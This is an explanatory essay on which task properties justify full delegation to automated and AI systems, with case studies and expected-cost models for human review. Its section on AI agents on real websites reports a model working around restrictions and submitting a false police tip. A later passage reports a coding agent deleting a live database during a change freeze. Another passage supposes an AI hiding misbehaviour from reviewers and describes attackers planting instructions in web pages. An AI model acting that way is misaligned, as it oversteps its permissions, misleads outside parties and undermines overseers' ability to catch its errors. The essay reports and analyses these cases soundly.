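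Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the fault within seconds and use an existing procedure to switch off the motor that moves the tail. The US House transportation committee later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found that when Boeing tested how pilots reacted to the tail's movement, it left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

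A knowledgeable person could sometimes rescue the aircraft. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same plane had the same fault, and its crew landed safely after cutting power to the motor. An extra pilot happened to be travelling in the cockpit and helped them, but a fallback should not depend on that kind of luck.

Boeing's redesign, which US regulators approved in November 2020, compares readings from two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ. MCAS can now act only once each time the nose gets too high, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Most of these changes limit what the software can do when it is wrong, which reduces the demands on the crew.

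### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, long before a patient notices. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to screen for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

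Abràmoff and colleagues ran the main trial at ten US primary care sites with 900 participants. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a few hours of training. For comparison, a specialist reading centre assessed more detailed images of the same eyes. Among participants with usable results, the software detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease (87%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (90%). Both results beat targets agreed with the FDA in advance. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, but the use of an outside reading centre makes it hard to attribute the result to his interest in the company.

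The software missed 25 people, and no doctor was there to notice. This is tolerable because the disease usually develops over years, so most of those patients would get another chance to be diagnosed at their next annual test. The same miss rate would be unacceptable for a condition that blinds people within a week.

If a photograph is too poor to read, the software prompts the operator to take another. If repeated attempts fail, the operator can use drops to widen the pupils. A patient whose images are still unreadable gets a referral to a specialist instead of a result. This happened to about 4% of participants in the trial. The clinic can't mistake "unreadable" for "healthy", which would be the most dangerous way for the software to fail.

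The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's diagnosis when clinics use it as intended, and carries malpractice insurance. Clinics still have to make sure patients hear about referrals. This is one company's commitment, not a general legal rule, but it gives a patient with a wrong result someone to hold responsible.

Screening also helps only if people turn up for it. In a 2024 trial by Wolf and colleagues, 164 young people with diabetes received either an AI eye test at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed the test. A specialist might find more disease in each patient, but only 22% of the referred group saw one.

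### An insulin pump with limits

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin for life. Too little harms them over hours or days, and too much can kill them in their sleep. An automated system measures glucose under the skin every few minutes, predicts where it is heading, and raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin from a pump. Nobody could approve each adjustment, because there are hundreds a day and many come at night.

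In a 2019 trial, Brown and colleagues randomly assigned 168 people to spend six months using either an automated system or a pump and sensor they controlled themselves. The automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% of the day to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was about 2.6 hours a day. No one in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. After a pump failure, one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by a lack of insulin.

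Users still enter what they eat, because insulin acts too slowly for the pump to wait until a meal shows up in the readings. The software also limits how much extra insulin it can give. If the sensor's signal disappears, the pump returns to a rate that the user and doctor set beforehand.

The pump can't simply stop, the way a car can pull over at the side of the road. An hour without insulin is usually safe, but a night without it may not be. If the tube is blocked, the software can order more insulin but can't deliver it. The user has to respond to alarms and change the tube, so the user fully delegates the dose between meals but not the whole treatment.

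### AI agents on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that the company's AI model, Claude, took on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case a model submitted a false tip to a police website. The police marked the tip as spam and complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

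Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Waymo responded similarly to its freeway incidents by withdrawing its system from freeways.

The two-month delay worries me more than the false tip. When a Waymo enters a construction zone, its passenger, other drivers and often a police officer are there to notice. When an agent fills in a form, the page looks the same to its owner whether or not the agent should have sent it. Someone outside the company may be the first to see the mistake, and may not know that an AI made it.

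These incidents don't show that agents can never act alone. The automated check on Claude Code's commands works without a person and stopped far more planted dangers than people did. But that check has a narrow job and a simple safe response, blocking the command. An agent with a browser and a goal has no narrow job or simple safe response unless its developers provide them.

### What the successes share

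Three features recur in the systems that worked: a bounded domain, a safe stop and clear authority.

| System | Bounded domain | Safe stop | Clear authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo on city streets | Yes, mapped areas | Yes, it can pull over | Mostly; remote staff advise |
| Fighter jet system | Yes, the last seconds before impact | Yes, it climbs and returns control | Yes, the pilot can override it |
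| Eye screening | Yes, certain patients and images | Yes, a referral | Yes, the software gives the result |
| Insulin pump | Yes, doses between meals | For a while, at a preset rate | Yes, the user handles meals |
| TCAS at Überlingen | Yes, aircraft on a collision course | No, the aircraft had to move apart | No, two conflicting instructions |
| Original MCAS | Yes, when the nose was high | No, it kept pushing | No, pilots did not know about it |
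| Agents on real websites | No | No, they often worked around restrictions | Unclear once they got past a restriction |

A system with no human fallback needs more than a bounded domain. The limit has to be something the system can detect reliably, or something that physically stops it, such as a missing internet connection. MCAS had a narrower job than any robotaxi, but its limits depended on one sensor, and when that sensor was wrong the software acted far outside the conditions it was meant for. Waymo's cars had the same problem when they failed to treat a closed lane as closed.

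A safe stop also has to suit the task. Refusing to give a result is harmless in eye screening but useless in a jet about to hit a mountain. The system also needs a good rule for when to start again, as the school bus incident shows.

Seven cases chosen with hindsight can't prove that these features caused the results. The successful systems also had a measurable outcome and a comparison with what people did before. Without Waymo's mileage or the reading centre's images, nobody would know whether those systems had succeeded.

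## Which properties of a task justify full delegation?

Full delegation makes sense when the drawbacks of involving a person outweigh the benefits. That depends on the task as well as the AI, so the same model can warrant more authority in one job than in another.

### Time to respond

A short deadline favours delegation, because a person may respond too late to prevent harm. Aborted take-offs are a well-studied example. If an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise continue the take-off. Inagaki (2003) writes in *Adaptive Automation* that the pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide, and start to slow down.

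Inagaki built a probability model in which the sensor can raise a false alarm, the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, and wrong or late decisions have different consequences. In this model, the pilot should have the final decision far below V1. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, who should have it depends on the situation.

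A clearer display makes the pilot's job easier. When an "Engine failure" warning appears during takeoff, the pilot should stop if the plane is below V1, the decision speed, and continue if it is above, so Inagaki suggested displaying "Abort" or "Go" instead. But in an experiment he ran with two colleagues, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority shifted between pilot and computer.

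*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares a car that warns an inattentive driver with one that brakes by itself. Both cars have to detect the emergency and that the driver isn't braking, but the warning works only if the driver then responds. Suppose each car detects both in 95% of emergencies and drivers respond in time to 60% of warnings. Automatic braking then prevents 95% of the crashes, and warnings prevent 57%. But needless braking can cause a rear-end crash, while a needless warning is usually just annoying.

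### Reversibility and the cost of an error

Letting an AI system act without prior approval does little harm if someone can undo its mistakes quickly and completely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out five criteria for how much autonomy to give AI that writes, defends and tests software, and treats reversibility as the most important. The others are the severity of the harm, the time available, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the AI's inputs. Under these criteria, removing duplicate security alerts qualifies for full autonomy, while changing login code requires a person's approval.

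Undoing a command doesn't always undo its effects. An agent can recall an email, for example, but people may already have read it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends describing "undo" in terms of consequences, and requiring more evidence and independent review for actions that are harder to repair. Compensation can also leave harm unrepaired, as when a company refunds a customer whose flight its agent wrongly cancelled, but the customer still misses a wedding. Because of such cases, *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agent actions into five classes of reversibility, warns that the classes can't replace a judgment of how severe the harm would be.

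Not every irreversible action needs a person's approval. A rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) refers an action to a person if the agent's chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if it costs more than a set limit. Taken literally, this rule would require a shop to approve every order confirmation email, because it can't unsend them. Most of those emails are harmless, so reviewing them all would waste the reviewers' attention.

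The more harm an error would do, the more it matters to choose the better decision-maker, which isn't always a person. When a jet is about to hit a mountain, an error would be disastrous, and the computer should act. High stakes favour human review only if the reviewer catches enough of the errors.

### Ease of checking and visible failure

A person doesn't have to check the result of a task if software can do so reliably. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes dividing a task until a person or software can check each part, and only then delegating the task. If an agent plans a conference, for example, a spreadsheet can check that the budget adds up, but the organisers have to judge whether the speakers are good.

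Ease of checking can also be a reason to keep a person involved. If someone can verify a result in five seconds, skipping the review saves little time and removes a protection against errors. The case for delegation is strongest when software does the checking, or when a person can check afterwards and still reverse the action.

A task is also safer to delegate if people will notice when it fails. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a user can see a chatbot's wrong answer and discard it, whereas an agent's wrong action changes something outside the conversation, and its later steps may build on the mistake before anyone notices. When failures are visible, the owner can also count them to estimate how reliable the agent is. But noticing a failure prevents lasting harm only if there is still time to repair the damage.

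### A bounded domain and measured reliability

A bounded domain favours delegation if the system can detect the domain's limits or something else enforces them. It also lets a person make the important decision in advance. An accountable person defines which actions the system may take at speed and within what bounds, which Ghanem calls an action envelope. For example, a security system might block a suspicious internet address for an hour and then automatically lift the block. Nobody has to approve each block because someone has already decided that wrongly blocking an address for an hour is acceptable.

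A low error rate, measured under the conditions in which the system will work, is probably the most direct argument for delegation. But people are bad at comparing very small rates. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) notes that people tend to treat chances of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million as the same. For an agent that takes a million actions a day, the first rate means ten errors a day and the second means one every 100 days.

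### Contested values and personal accountability

A low error rate is a weaker argument for delegation when people disagree about what a good result is, because they also disagree about what counts as an error. An AI might predict how many patients each of two hospital budgets would save, but better predictions won't settle whether to favour the youngest patients or the sickest.

The need for personal accountability is also a reason to have a person make the decision, provided they have real control over it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to absorb the blame, without giving them meaningful control.

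People's preferences are further from full delegation than error rates alone would suggest. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) asked Americans how much AI involvement they wanted in 100 tasks, from 1 (no AI) to 4 (AI only). No task averaged 3.5 or more, which the researchers counted as a preference for full automation. People wanted more automation where they trusted the machine's ability (a correlation of 0.52 for tasks they would do themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would give to an expert). The relation between risk and desired automation was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

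The survey is old, and each task's rating in each version came from only four or five people. It also measured what people want, which may differ from what works. But some answers suggest a reason against delegation that is unrelated to errors. People rated reading bedtime stories to their child at 1.8 and scheduling an important business meeting at 3.0, although they considered the meeting riskier. Even if the machine reads well, a parent who delegates the story misses the time with the child.

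### Choosing between a person and a machine

One calculation can combine many of these properties. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected value to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The calculation uses the probability of a failure, how often the person and the machine each miss failures and raise false alarms, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions.

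Suppose a chemical plant has a dangerous fault in 1 of every 1,000 periods. A missed fault costs $1 million and a needless shutdown costs $10,000. The operator misses 10% of faults and shuts the plant down needlessly in 0.5% of normal periods. The machine misses 2% of faults but shuts the plant down needlessly in 2% of normal periods.

| | Missed faults, per period | Needless shutdowns, per period | Total |
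| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | $100 | $50 | $150 |
| Machine | $20 | $200 | $220 |

The operator is the cheaper choice, even though the machine catches more faults. If faults were ten times as common and neither's accuracy changed, the operator's errors would cost about $1,050 per period and the machine's about $398, so the plant should choose the machine.

### When review is worth its cost

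The plant has to choose between a person and a machine. With an AI agent, the question is often whether someone should review what it proposes to do. Let

- *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, and *C* the cost if it goes ahead
- *d* be the chance that review catches a wrong action
- *r* be the cost of reviewing one action
- *f* be the chance that review blocks a correct action, and *K* the cost of that.

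Without review, errors cost *p*·*C* per action on average. With review, the owner pays *r* each time, still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, *p*·(1 − *d*)·*C*, and loses (1 − *p*)·*f*·*K* from correct actions that the reviewer blocks. Review is therefore cheaper than delegation when

*p*·*d*·*C* > *r* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*K*

Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is wrong, each review costs $0.50, and the reviewer never blocks a correct action (*f* = 0). If the reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, review is worth paying for when an error costs more than 0.50 / (0.001 × 0.136), or about $3,676. That threshold falls to about $562 if the reviewer catches 89% of errors, the automated check's rate.

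An automated check would probably cost much less than $0.50 per action. The table shows how much the answer changes if the check costs one cent, and if a person then reviews every action it allows.

| Review | Cost per action | Worth paying if an error costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person who catches 13.6% | $0.50 | $3,676 |
| Reviewer who catches 89% | $0.50 | $562 |
| Automated check that catches 89% | $0.01 | $11 |
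| Person who reviews what the check allows | $0.50 | About $88,000 |

The last figure is so high because few errors are left and the testers caught only about 5% of them. Reviewing a few risky actions can be worthwhile even though reviewing everything twice rarely is. If the riskiest 1% of actions contain half of all the errors, each of those actions has a 5% chance of being wrong. It is then worth paying a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of those errors if an error costs more than about $74.

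Wrongly blocked actions make review less attractive. If the person blocks 3% of correct actions and each block costs $20 in delay, the first threshold in the table rises from $3,676 to about $8,100. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of AI supervisors, lets the supervisor approve or replace each irreversible action before an agent takes it. Under its instructions, both letting a mistake through and disrupting an agent that would have succeeded count against the supervisor.

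For an urgent task where the system proceeds unless someone objects, *d* must be multiplied by the chance that the reviewer acts before the deadline. A reviewer who recognises 89% of errors but responds in time only 5% of the time prevents about 4.5% of them, so the threshold rises from $562 to about $11,200. If the system waits for approval instead, a slow reviewer still prevents the errors they recognise, but the cost of waiting adds to *r*.

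### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality treats each review as separate, but reviewers tire. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) assumes that people perform worse as they receive more cases. In its model, the best policy for any given workload is to refer the cases where human judgment would reduce the expected cost most. A company therefore can't calculate the value of one review using a catch rate of 89% and assume that rate will hold when it gives the reviewer 500 more cases.

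An agent's unreviewed errors can also make later unreviewed actions more harmful, an effect that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models. In one example, the harm from an unreviewed action, before counting this effect, is a third of the cost of reviewing it. Reviewing nothing would be cheapest if errors didn't affect later actions, but because they do, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The model is conceptual, and the exact share depends on assumed numbers.

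A second reviewer helps less when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Ghanem gives the chance that an error escapes both a builder and a checker as the product of their average error rates plus a covariance, which is positive when both tend to fail on the same cases. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. If their errors had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16, and the last threshold in the table would be about $33,000 instead of $88,000. Two AI models can also miss the same errors, even if different companies sell them, because developers train on much of the same public data.

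Deliberate misbehaviour can make *d* far too optimistic. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page will try to make the agent's next action look routine to the reviewer, and an AI that is hiding something could do the same. Accidental errors aren't designed to escape review, so a good record against them is weak evidence of safety against either threat. Ghanem would let only people disable safety controls or widen an agent's limits, however reliable the agent has been.

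Often nobody knows the error rate, *p*. As with the travel agent's 200 bookings, a system can have a clean record and still have a fairly high error rate. After 300 clean actions, *p* could still be 1%. At that rate, the reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors is worth paying if an error costs more than $368, a tenth of the earlier figure.

Expected value is also a poor guide to catastrophic losses. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has an expected cost of $1,000, but a company worth $100 million would not survive the loss. The company needs a separate limit on the worst loss that an agent can cause. *Metis AI* (2026) adds that a one-off calculation undervalues the option to wait. For example, a firm that deletes its old records today can't use them if it learns next month that it needs them for a lawsuit.

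The inequality adds up harms without accounting for who suffers them. A benefits system could have a low overall error rate and still wrongly reject disabled applicants five times as often as others. Review might not be worthwhile on average, but that would be a bad reason to deny it to those applicants.

Finally, the inequality omits skill loss, which lowers *d* for later reviews. Practising without AI therefore counts as wasted time, because its benefit comes later.

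### Placing five tasks on the scale

#### Collision avoidance

The machine should have full control of collision avoidance in the last seconds before a crash, because a person has almost no chance of responding in time and the machine's job is narrow. Even a person who responds promptly can miss a step. Inagaki describes the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in which the pilots reacted immediately to a terrain warning but left the speed brakes extended. Inagaki thinks the crash could have been prevented if the brakes had retracted automatically.

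Frequent false alarms would strengthen the case for warning a person instead of letting the system act, because needless manoeuvres can also cause crashes. Having more time to respond would strengthen it too. If a system predicts a conflict between two aircraft ten minutes ahead, a controller can consider the weather and other traffic before choosing a new route.

#### Motorway driving

For now, drivers should do the driving on motorways and delegate only emergency braking to the car. Supervised driving requires people to monitor the car, which many do badly, and they may need longer to understand the traffic than a sudden hazard allows. Waymo's good record comes from city streets, and its cars have had trouble with closed freeway lanes, which is a reason not to assume that record would hold on motorways.

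A strong safety record on motorways, including roadworks, would justify moving straight to full delegation there. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million driverless miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars do better. Evidence about injuries would come sooner. Supervised driving would become the better choice if a fair comparison showed that it led to fewer serious crashes than manual driving with automatic braking by the same kinds of driver.

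Drivers might not accept every kind of intervention, however safe. In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were less willing to let the car block a lane change, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. A possible compromise is a steering wheel that stiffens but still lets the driver turn it.

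#### Screening scans

How much of screening to delegate depends on the disease. AI can fully take over screening for diabetic eye disease in the patients for whom regulators have authorised it, because the disease usually develops slowly and patients are tested again in a year. Breast screening should stay supervised for now, with at least one radiologist reading every scan and a second radiologist also reading the riskiest ones.

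The most important unknown in breast screening is how many cancers a radiologist would catch among scans the AI rates as low risk. Suppose 1 in 5,000 of these scans contains a cancer the AI missed. A reading costs $10, and the radiologist wrongly recalls 2% of healthy women at a cost of $200 each. If the radiologist catches 30% of the missed cancers, reading the scans is worthwhile if missing a cancer costs more than about $233,000, which is plausible for a disease that can kill. If the radiologist catches only 5%, the threshold rises to about $1.4 million.

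Cancers would be extremely rare in these scans, and people often miss rare targets, so the lower catch rate is a real possibility. If a trial confirmed it, hospitals would have a good case for delegating the low-risk scans to the AI.

#### Deleting production data

An agent should need a person's approval to delete production data. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. The data was recovered from a snapshot, a saved copy of the system. The vendor then separated development data from production data, improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

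Suppose losing the database would cost $2 million and one in 1,000 of the agent's deletions is wrong. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the errors prevents an average loss of $272 per deletion, far more than the $0.50 the review costs. But an average loss of $1,728 per deletion remains, so the agent also needs narrow permissions, and the owner needs a backup that the agent can't delete.

A backup could justify fully delegating this task if the owner has first tested restoring from it. If the owner can restore everything within an hour and a mistake then costs only $3,000, the same reviewer saves about $0.41 per deletion, which is less than the review costs. A backup would not help if the law required the company to keep the original records untouched.

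#### Choosing treatment near the end of life

Treatment decisions near the end of life should stay with the patient, or someone who can speak for the patient, with advice from a doctor. An AI could estimate how long each treatment might extend life and what side effects it might have, but two patients with identical forecasts can reasonably choose differently if one wants to live until a grandchild is born and the other wants to go home.

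Lubars and Tan did not ask about this decision specifically, but their respondents wanted little AI involvement in similar ones. When an expert would do the task, respondents rated cancer diagnosis 2.0 on average, treatment planning 1.6, and explaining the diagnosis and options to the patient 1.4.

More accurate forecasts would improve the advice, but the patient should still decide. Once the patient has decided, some narrower tasks could be delegated. If a patient has chosen comfort over longer life and agreed to limits on a pain-relief drug, a well-tested pump could adjust the dose within those limits overnight. The patient would still decide whether to resume treatment aimed at prolonging life.
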